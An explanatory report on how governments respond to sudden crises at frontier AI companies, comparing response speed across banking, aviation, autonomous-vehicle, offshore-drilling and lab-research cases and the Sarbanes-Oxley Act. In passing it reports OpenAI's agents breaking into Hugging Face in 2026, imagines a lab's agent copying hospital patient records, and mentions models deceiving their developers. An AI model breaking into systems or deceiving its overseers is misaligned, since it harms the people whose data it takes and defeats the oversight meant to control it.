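# How governments respond to a sudden crisis at a frontier AI company

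## What is a governance shock, and how can a government's response be measured?

A governance shock is a sudden public event showing that outsiders cannot rely on a company's own leadership, controls or disclosures. Governments have dealt with such events in banking, aviation, oil and accounting for decades. Since 2023 they have also dealt with them at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These events have ranged from a boardroom fight to break-ins by AI models at other organisations. Government responses also vary widely. An official may comment the same day, an agency may demand documents some weeks later or order a product off the market, and a legislature may take a year or more to pass a law, or never pass one. Comparing these responses requires consistent categories for what a government did and a consistent measure of how soon it acted.

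### Frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind. The everyday term has no precise boundary, so legislators have had to set one. California did so by computing power in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

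New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally used a different test, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers later replaced that test with one based on revenue, as another firm, Morrison Foerster, explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. These thresholds determine whether an authority can use the law against a given company in a crisis.

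### Three kinds of shock

Some governance shocks are fights over who runs the company, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Others come from deceiving investors or regulators. Enron, a US energy trader, hid debts from its shareholders until it collapsed in 2001. The rest are failures to control the product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

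The kind of shock largely determines which officials have rules to enforce. A board may be within its rights when it dismisses a chief executive, whereas securities regulators routinely handle cases of lying to shareholders. If nobody has written safety rules for a product, it is less clear who can act on a control failure. It can become a question of deception, however, if the company has advertised how safe the product is. Officials with no authority over how a lab trains its models may therefore still have authority over what it says about them. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report based on an unnamed source, described the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) taking this route in October 2026, when it demanded both documents about security incidents and marketing materials from OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 similarly prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading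 statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Political scientists have an older and wider concept called the focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups then work to expand or contain the issue. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* connects these events with policy windows, the short periods when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a law can pass.

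A governance shock can be a focusing event, but either can occur without the other. An earthquake can be a focusing event and reveal nothing about any company's management, while a boardroom fight can be a governance shock even if it ends within days and hurts no one outside the firm. Research on focusing events also deals mainly with agendas and legislation, the slow part of a government's response. A regulator that already has the necessary authority can act before the agenda changes.

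### The ladder of responses

The table sets out the forms a response can take, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form of response | What the government does | Must the company obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or hearing | An official comments in public, or legislators question executives who attend by choice | No |
| Voluntary accord | Officials and companies agree on promises that no court will enforce | No |
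| Information demand | An authority compels documents or testimony | Yes, but the business carries on |
| Halt order | An authority stops an activity or withdraws a product, for example by grounding an aircraft or suspending a permit | Yes |
| Conditional permission | An authority lets the activity continue or resume on stated terms | Yes, for as long as the company wants the permission |
| Takeover or rescue | An official takes control of a failing company and runs, sells or closes it (receivership), or the state supplies money to keep it alive | Yes in a receivership; a rescue usually brings terms |
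| New statute | A legislature changes the law for every company of a given type | Yes, once the law is in force |

The ranking is a judgement about how far each response reaches, and some of it is debatable. Conditional permission ranks above the halt order because a halt only stops the company, while conditions can dictate for years how it works. A statute ranks highest because it outlasts the crisis and also binds competitors, yet a mild disclosure law may cost a company far less than a week with its main product off the market.

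In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid". *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes it as a ladder of sanctions in which the enforcer always starts with persuasion and escalates only when persuasion fails, with coercion as the last resort. Their advice was meant for inspectors who deal with the same firms year after year. Governments facing a sudden crisis often don't follow this order, and they may use several levels of the pyramid at once. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading US AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied on what he called "self-policing". A day later, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The compulsory demands followed on 14 October.

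Jawboning is harder to rank. It is official pressure on a company to act "voluntarily", backed by the possibility of sanctions. If a lab withdraws a model after a minister telephones, users lose the model just as they would under a halt order. But because the government issued no order, the episode ranks low on a scale of legal force and is left out of any count of binding acts.

"Binding" is also a matter of degree. The FTC, for example, can use a civil investigative demand to obtain existing documents, testimony and written answers to questions. Under the FTC's guidance for businesses, the company has up to 14 days to meet the agency's staff and 20 days to petition for the demand to be narrowed or withdrawn. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it defies the court's order. A demand is not an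 accusation, since some recipients are only witnesses and the staff may close the case after reading the documents.

### Standing power and the authorities that hold it

A standing power is a legal power that an authority already held on the day of the shock. It need not mention the technology involved. The statute behind the FTC's demands prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. That wording is broad enough to cover chatbots, so the agency could open its investigation without waiting for an AI law.

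A regulator may have the power to ask questions but not the power to stop anything. To forbid a practice, the FTC can hold a trial-type proceeding before an administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction, according to its overview of its authority (FTC, 2025). An order from the administrative proceeding generally becomes final 60 days after service. Both routes take longer than an aviation regulator's grounding order, which needs no judge's consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to a similar gap on 30 November 2026, when he urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

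These are the authorities that matter most for frontier AI labs:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects US consumers from unfair or deceptive practices and enforces competition law.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors in the United States, including Anthropic, whose shares began trading publicly in November 2026.
- The US Commerce Department runs export controls, and with an "is informed" letter it can tell one named company that a specified export now needs a licence, without issuing a general rule first.
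- State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws; eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law.
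- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models and has no power to give a company orders.

### Measuring speed

A government's response time is measured from public disclosure, the day the public can first learn of the failure, whoever reveals it. The dates of the first official statement, the first binding act and the first statute should be recorded separately. The first binding act is the first government step after the shock that the company is legally required to obey. A demand for information therefore counts, but statements, voluntary hearings and accords do not.

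Mixing up these dates makes governments look faster or slower than they were. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC's investigation began in the summer of 2026 and was publicly confirmed about two weeks before the FTC issued its demands on 14 October. Only the demands bound the companies to do anything. The FTC keeps most investigations confidential, and an agency like it could have served an earlier demand without anyone outside knowing, so a recorded "first binding act" is the first one that became public.

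Statutes raise a similar difficulty because a law has several possible dates. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the governor signed it on 19 December. She signed an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The signing date is the better measure of how quickly a political system decided. Companies don't have to comply until the effective date, which in this case is more than a year later.

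The choice of starting date can change the result even more. Suppose that on 1 March a lab's AI agent copies patient records from a hospital's server. The lab's engineers find traces of the intrusion on 10 April, and a newspaper reveals it on 20 May. A minister comments on 22 May, a regulator orders the lab to hand over its logs on 9 June, and a new law receives its final signature on 16 March of the following year.

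| Clock starts at | First official statement | First binding act | First statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (1 March) | 82 days | 100 days | 380 days |
| Discovery (10 April) | 42 days | 60 days | 340 days |
| Disclosure (20 May) | 2 days | 20 days | 300 days |

The regulator's response time is five times as long when measured from the harm rather than from the disclosure, while the legislature's is only about a quarter longer. The choice of starting point can also reverse the ranking of two regulators. Suppose a second lab discloses its own failure ten days after the harm, and its regulator issues a binding order 45 days after the disclosure. The first regulator is faster when measured from disclosure (20 days against 45) but slower when measured from the harm (100 days against 55).

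Public disclosure is the fairest starting point for judging a government's response, because officials can seldom respond to what a company has kept to itself, and its date is usually the easiest to establish. But where the law requires private reports, officials may learn of a shock before the public does. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public records law. New York's law, as signed in December 2025, allowed 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the invented lab had owed California such a report, officials could have known by 25 April, 25 days before the public disclosure. Many shocks would not trigger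 a report, though, because under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its own developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Finding a problem and acting on it are separate delays, and a single total doesn't show which is longer. Drug withdrawals are a real example. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median delay was 18 years from a drug's launch to its first withdrawal, and 6 years from the first published report of an adverse reaction to that withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 10 years and 3 years. When reports of harm came sooner after launch, the time from report to withdrawal did not get correspondingly shorter.

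A last difficulty is that some shocks never produce a response. Shocks that lead to a statute are exceptions, so an average response time calculated only from them is unrepresentative. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, an undated post by a small research project, is an extreme example. It gives a median of 2,032 days from the first documentation of an AI failure to the point where some authority could enforce rules against it, but only 9 of its 90 cases had reached that point. The median is also of little use for judging reactions to a public crisis, because the count starts long before most officials would have heard of the problem.

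Statistical methods called time-to-event models handle such gaps better because they keep unfinished cases in the calculation. *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) used them to study how quickly 124 countries introduced lockdown measures, measuring the time from the first confirmed case and, separately, from the first death. It also distinguished the date of the first measures from the date when measures reached their strictest level. There are too few AI cases to estimate much, but they can be recorded the same way, with a dated entry of "none so far" where no law has passed. As of 4 December 2026, that was still the entry for a federal AI safety statute after that year's incidents. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that day that Congress had several bills and drafts but no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

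## How fast do regulators act when they already have the power to stop a company?

In the cases below, regulators already had the power to stop a company, and the first halt came anywhere from one day to more than three months after the public learned of the problem. All of these cases ended in some kind of halt, so they show how quickly officials can act but not how often they choose to. In two of them, officials held back for a long time even though they knew of serious problems and had powers to act.

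### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), based in California, mainly served technology companies and their investors. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the group announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. The next day, over eight hours, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits, according to California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI, 2023).

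The DFPI supervised the bank under its state charter and could close it. California law lets the department's commissioner take over a bank "without any prior notice or opportunity to be heard" (Public.Law, *Financial Code section 592*). The commissioner used that power on 10 March. DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) records that the bank had ended the previous day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, and concludes that it was insolvent and operating unsafely. The commissioner appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, as receiver. No US official has an equivalent power to take over a frontier AI lab.

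On 10 March the FDIC (2023) promised SVB's customers full access to their insured deposits by Monday, but insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. Two days later the government guaranteed all deposits. It again used a power it already had, the "systemic risk exception" to the normal limits on what the FDIC may spend on a failed bank. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception, and the Treasury Secretary approved it after consulting the President, according to *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023). Shareholders got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs. On 13 March the FDIC (2023) moved the deposits to a temporary "bridge bank" under a new chief executive. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to buy the deposits and loans on 26 March. Fortune (2023) reported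 that the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

California's order described Silicon Valley Bank as financially sound until 9 March 2023. But supervisors at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the bank's main federal supervisor, had been recording problems there for years. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review counts 31 open supervisory findings at the time of the failure, about triple the number at comparable banks. Supervisors use findings to tell managers what to fix, but a court would not enforce them. In the Fed's list, 12 of the 31 required immediate attention, the oldest dated from June 2019, and six about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals dated from November 2021, sixteen months before the run.

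Supervisors were slow to take stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). They still rated its liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. SVB failed before they delivered it. In 2021 they had told the bank to expect a similar memorandum about its information technology, but they dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

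Reviewers disagree about why supervisors hesitated before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed looser oversight of mid-sized banks after a 2018 law, and pressure on supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. That review took just over six weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warned that further work might lead to different conclusions. The Fed later hired the consultancy Starling to conduct a second review, which the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* presented as a remedy for the first one's haste and narrow scope. Starling's preliminary findings came out in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling rejected the 2018 changes as a cause and pointed to a "culture of risk aversion", in which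 some staff thought it safer to do nothing until they were certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the new review of rewriting history and had earlier questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, the Fed's former head of supervision. The Fed has not released the full text, so outsiders can't yet check Starling's reasoning.

The two reviews agree that supervisors had identified the weaknesses, or should have, about a year before the collapse, and that confusion over who could decide slowed them down. The same institution could not deliver a memorandum in seven months, yet it helped arrange a guarantee of every deposit in a weekend. Before the run, supervisors who wanted to act had to persuade colleagues that a profitable bank was in danger. By the evening of 9 March, the danger was clear from the bank's cash balance.

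### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had less certain evidence. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX 8, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had crashed in October 2018 and killed 189. Investigators eventually traced both accidents to flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In the first days after the second crash, nobody could be sure the causes were the same.

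China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed with a ban from 19:00 UTC on 12 March, which it described as a precaution, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019). In its safety directive, EASA (2019) reasoned that it could not rule out a common cause of the two crashes, and that this was enough to suspend flights until it knew more.

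The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted positive evidence of a link before grounding the Boeing 737 Max. On 12 March 2019 it said there was "no basis to order" a grounding, but it ordered one less than 24 hours later, as Skift's *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 Max Jets in Reversal of Earlier Stance* reported. The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect immediately on 13 March and relied on existing emergency powers over air safety. It barred US airlines from flying the 737-8 and 737-9, and barred other operators from flying them in US territory.

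The FAA acted last partly because it had the most to retract. It had certified the MAX, and most other regulators had relied on that certification. After the Lion Air crash, it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, made public a year later at a congressional hearing, estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. Grounding the aircraft in March 2019 meant admitting that the instructions to pilots had not been enough. Boeing also had unusual access to the government. Its chief executive telephoned President Trump on 12 March, but that doesn't prove the call delayed the grounding.

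The FAA's reason for changing its position is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data. Canada's transport minister had also cited satellite data when he grounded the aircraft earlier that day. A week later, in a notice to foreign authorities, the FAA (2019) said the new information showed similarities between the two accidents. But Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the decision a retreat, made after airlines and regulators in dozens of countries had acted. Both explanations fit, because the evidence gave the FAA a reason to change its position and its isolation made the old one harder to maintain. The department's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers had recommended a grounding sooner, but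 senior officials chose to wait for better data.

The US grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA let airlines fly the MAX again once they had corrected each aircraft, completed maintenance and trained their pilots. In the notice rescinding the grounding order, the FAA (2022) said a new airworthiness directive would replace it for the existing US fleet. The FAA also kept the job of approving each newly built MAX itself. Congress passed an aircraft certification law in December 2020. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and China, which had grounded it first, did not clear it until that December.

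The FAA was much faster the next time. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. No one died. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines had inspected them. It expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. It approved a detailed inspection procedure on 24 January, and flights resumed within days.

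On the same date, the FAA used its authority over Boeing's factories to bar the company from expanding MAX production, which held output to 38 a month. The cap lasted 21 months, until the agency allowed 42 a month in October 2025, whereas airlines were without their aircraft for only about three weeks. The FAA imposed the cap to address poor quality control at Boeing and its suppliers, which inspecting the delivered aircraft could not fix.

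### Cruise

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two state agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether its cars could use public roads without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry paying passengers.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

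Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the department, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full recording on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial operation, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

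The DMV's rules allow a suspension if the vehicles are unsafe for public use or if the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. The DMV cited both grounds in its notice and said the omission had hindered its assessment of the cars. The dates alone don't show which ground mattered more, because the full recording revealed both a worse driving error and an incomplete account.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the video in several meetings with officials but poor internet connections had interfered. It also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October, and that the staff who attended had not mentioned the dragging. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, though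 it was investigating its own client.

The later penalties were mainly for Cruise's reporting. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, both over incomplete disclosures. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. It had addressed the driving itself by recalling 950 cars and changing their software. Officials' trust in the company's reports was harder to restore than the manoeuvre, which a software update could fix fairly quickly. Cruise had not returned to driverless passenger service when General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

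### Deepwater Horizon

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US Interior Department tried to stop a whole branch of an industry, whereas the DMV stopped one company. The floating rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 workers. The well leaked oil for almost three months.

The Interior Department regulated offshore drilling under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which allowed it to suspend operations that threatened serious harm to people or the environment. President Obama asked for a safety report within 30 days. Secretary Ken Salazar delivered it on 27 May, and Obama announced a six-month moratorium the same day. Salazar put it into force with a memorandum on 28 May. Operators could not start new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, and those drilling the 33 exploratory wells already under permit had to stop as soon as they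 safely could.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued, and other service companies joined the suit. On 22 June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the department could suspend drilling but found its reasoning inadequate. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most decisions by US agencies, courts set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", so an agency has to examine the relevant facts and explain how they lead to its choice.

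Feldman found that explanation missing on several points. The safety report described the failure of one rig, whose cause was still unknown, but gave no adequate reason for treating every other deepwater rig as an immediate danger. Feldman asked whether all aircraft were dangerous because one had proved to be. Most of the permitted rigs had passed government inspections since the explosion. The report also didn't justify the 500-foot line, since much of its discussion concerned drilling at 1,000 feet or more. The department had also failed to explain why it didn't choose narrower measures.

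The report's summary made matters worse by giving the impression that outside engineers had reviewed the moratorium. Several of them protested that they had seen a different, more limited proposal and that they opposed the blanket ban. The department's inspector general later traced the misleading impression to edits White House staff made shortly before publication.

On 8 July an appeals court refused to lift the injunction while the government appealed. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second, with a much longer explanation. The new order stopped largely the same rigs, but it defined the banned activity by the type of equipment in use instead of the depth of water. Beyond the risk of another explosion, Salazar argued that the industry had not shown it could contain a deepwater blowout and that the existing spill had tied up the ships and equipment needed to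 respond to another.

Salazar ended the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks before it was due to expire, after the department introduced stricter drilling rules. Operators still had to meet those rules and obtain new permits before they could resume drilling. On 28 February 2011, the department approved the first deepwater well of the kind it had suspended. Meanwhile, Feldman held the department in contempt for reimposing the ban, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had not expressly forbidden a new moratorium.

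### The pause on gain-of-function research

Governments can also stop research by withholding money, as the United States did in 2014 with some gain-of-function experiments on viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the experiments in dispute were those that might make a virus more harmful or more contagious. Supporters say this work helps the world prepare for pandemics, but critics think it could cause one. The dispute had intensified in 2011, when two research groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

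The immediate prompt was a series of laboratory accidents. In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. On 11 July it disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Workers had also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they damaged confidence in laboratory safety generally and gave new force to an older argument about the riskiest work.

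On 17 October 2014 the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a pause in new federal funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air. The pause did not cover studies of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. Officials also asked scientists already working on such projects, whether or not they had federal funding, to stop voluntarily.

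This was weaker than a halt order because the government was only withholding its own money, and a laboratory with private or foreign funding could legally carry on. But the pause lasted far longer than any of the halts described above except Cruise's, which the company never fully reversed. Officials had said the pause would end once there was a new policy on such research, but they set no firm deadline. An advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, three years and two months after it was announced, when the health department adopted a new review process for the most dangerous proposals. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions.

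### What makes a regulator fast

The table counts days from the first public disclosure to the first halt.

| Case | Public disclosure | First halt | Days | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-9 door plug | 5 January 2024 | 6 January 2024 | 1 | Emergency airworthiness directive |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 8 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 | 2 | State power to take over a bank |
| 737 MAX | 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 (US) | 3 (China 1, EU 2) | Emergency order on air safety |
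| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Suspension of permits |
| Deepwater Horizon | 20 April 2010 | 28 May 2010 | 38 | Suspension of offshore operations |
| Gain-of-function research | 11 July 2014 | 17 October 2014 | 98 | Control of federal grants |

The last starting date is the least certain because there were several accidents. The delay is 120 days if counted from the anthrax disclosure on 19 June.

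Every authority in the table already had the power to stop a company, which explains why all these halts came within months, but not why some took a day and others took months. The wording of the power explains part of the difference. California's commissioner had to find only one of several listed conditions, such as insolvency, which a balance sheet can establish. The Interior Department had to judge the threat posed by dozens of rigs, most of whose operators had done nothing wrong.

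The two Boeing episodes involved the same regulator and manufacturer, so comparing them shows the value of a product that officials can inspect. In the 2024 door plug episode, the FAA knew which part had failed and could tell airlines what to check. In 2019 the suspected cause was software whose role in the second crash was still unproven. Inspection made an even bigger difference to how long the grounding lasted, which was about three weeks in 2024 and 20 months after the crashes. Regulators can say when a halt will end if they can describe a safe product. Officials had no such description for gain-of-function research and spent three years writing one.

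A regulator also depends on what the company tells it. From the first evening, the DMV had the power to suspend Cruise, but it lacked the full recording for eleven days.

Most of the evidence that regulators act faster when others move first comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. The Flight Safety Foundation listed China, Indonesia, Australia, Singapore and several European countries among those that had acted by 12 March, and each of them made the FAA's position harder to defend. This kind of pressure arises only when several regulators have authority over the same product. California's banking commissioner acted quickly without it, because a bank run forces a decision within hours.

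Regulators can also be slow to act in the months before a crisis. The Fed had already identified problems at SVB, and the FAA had estimated how many more MAX crashes to expect, but neither used its strongest powers until the danger was public. Measuring response time from public disclosure leaves out this delay.

### Why some halt orders fail in court

A court blocked only one order in the table, the Interior Department's drilling moratorium, which took 38 days and was the slowest of the five directed at companies. California closed SVB with a two-page order written within a day of the run. Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to legal risk. The moratorium was vulnerable because it covered an industry while its evidence concerned one rig. Officials acted hastily at the end, when they attached a broad ban to a report that had not made the case for it.

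The faster orders were narrower. The FAA grounded two versions of one aircraft after two crashes, and the DMV acted against the company whose car had dragged the victim. The faster orders also had firmer legal support. The FAA's emergency statute lets it issue orders without notice and without following some normal procedures, and federal law generally bars courts from restraining the FDIC when it acts as a receiver. The moratorium had no comparable legal protection. The funding pause was difficult to challenge because scientists have no general right to a future grant.

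The Interior Department's loss in court had little practical effect. When the appeals court let the injunction stand, it noted that the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume. Within hours of Feldman's ruling, Salazar had promised a new moratorium, and few operators would restart an expensive well under that threat. The companies that sued got hardly any work during the 20 days without a valid ban.

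## When does a corporate scandal lead to a new law?

A regulator that already has the right power can stop a company within days, but a new law needs a legislative majority, and many scandals never produce one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on company accounts and the auditors who check them, is an unusually well-documented exception. Congress passed it after two accounting scandals eight months apart, and the drafts written between the two scandals show what each contributed.

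### Enron and WorldCom

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million after charges of about $1 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces the drive for reform to the October announcement.

Congress took up the subject quickly. Paul Sarbanes, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, held ten hearings between 12 February and 21 March 2002. On 24 April the House of Representatives passed a bill by Michael Oxley, a Republican, by 334 votes to 90. The bill would have created a board to review auditors' work, but the board could not have set auditing standards or required accounting firms to register with it. Sarbanes wanted a board that could do both.

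Sarbanes wrote his bill in response to Enron, but it moved with "rare speed" only after later scandals (CNN, 2002). The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* says the effort had lost momentum by the spring. Another CNN report recalled that President Bush and other Republicans had favoured the House version for months, and that the Sarbanes bill had seemed unlikely even to leave committee.

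However, the bill left committee before the second scandal. The Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002) records a vote of 17 to 4 on 18 June, with six Republicans in favour. Three days earlier, a jury had convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice (Congressional Research Service, 2002), though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. After the committee vote, nobody knew whether such a strong version of the bill could pass the full Senate and survive negotiations with the House.

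On 25 June WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by nearly $4 billion. It had recorded ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which made losses look like profits. When Sarbanes opened the Senate debate on 8 July, he contrasted this simple method with Enron's complicated partnerships, according to the Congressional Record's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). He also listed accounting problems at Adelphia, Tyco, Global Crossing and Xerox, and cited a poll in which only 29% of Americans trusted the financial information from brokers and companies. WorldCom was the largest in a run of scandals, so describing two shocks is a simplification.

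Resistance then collapsed. "Summary executions would get about 85 votes in the Senate right now," Oxley said, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. Both chambers approved a final text on 25 July, and Bush signed it on 30 July, 287 days after Enron's announcement and 35 days after WorldCom's.

In two 2002 papers, Mark Jickling, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, compared successive versions of the bill that became the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Auditor Reform Proposals* describes the text that left committee, and *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* sets out the later Senate and final texts.

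| Subject | Committee bill, before WorldCom | Final Act, after WorldCom |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of auditors | A new board registers and inspects firms, sets standards and punishes violations | Largely the same |
| Consulting by auditors | Auditors may not sell several kinds of service to companies they audit | Largely the same |
| Executives' responsibility | Chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts and internal controls | Also makes it a crime to certify a false statement knowingly |
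| Company loans to executives | Companies must disclose certain loans | Bans most loans |
| Criminal penalties for fraud | No separate section | Raises maximum prison terms for several offences from 5 years to 20 or 25, and penalties for destroying documents |
| Deadline for investors to sue | No change | 2 years from discovery or 5 from the fraud, instead of 1 and 3 |

The WorldCom scandal thus changed little in the design of the new system for supervising auditors, but it got that design through Congress and added punishments. Some of those punishments had already been proposed. The Congressional Record's *Corporations* (2002), an index to that year's proceedings, lists a Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act before the Senate on 12 March, and a section of the final law has the same name. The parties then competed to propose harsher sentences. The Senate voted to double the maximum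 sentence for several crimes to 10 years, and a day later the House passed a bill with maximums of 20 or 25 years. The House's maximums became law. The ban on loans was a more recent idea. The committee had wanted only disclosure, but on 9 July Bush called on companies' pay committees to stop such loans, and six days later the Senate's text prohibited most of them.

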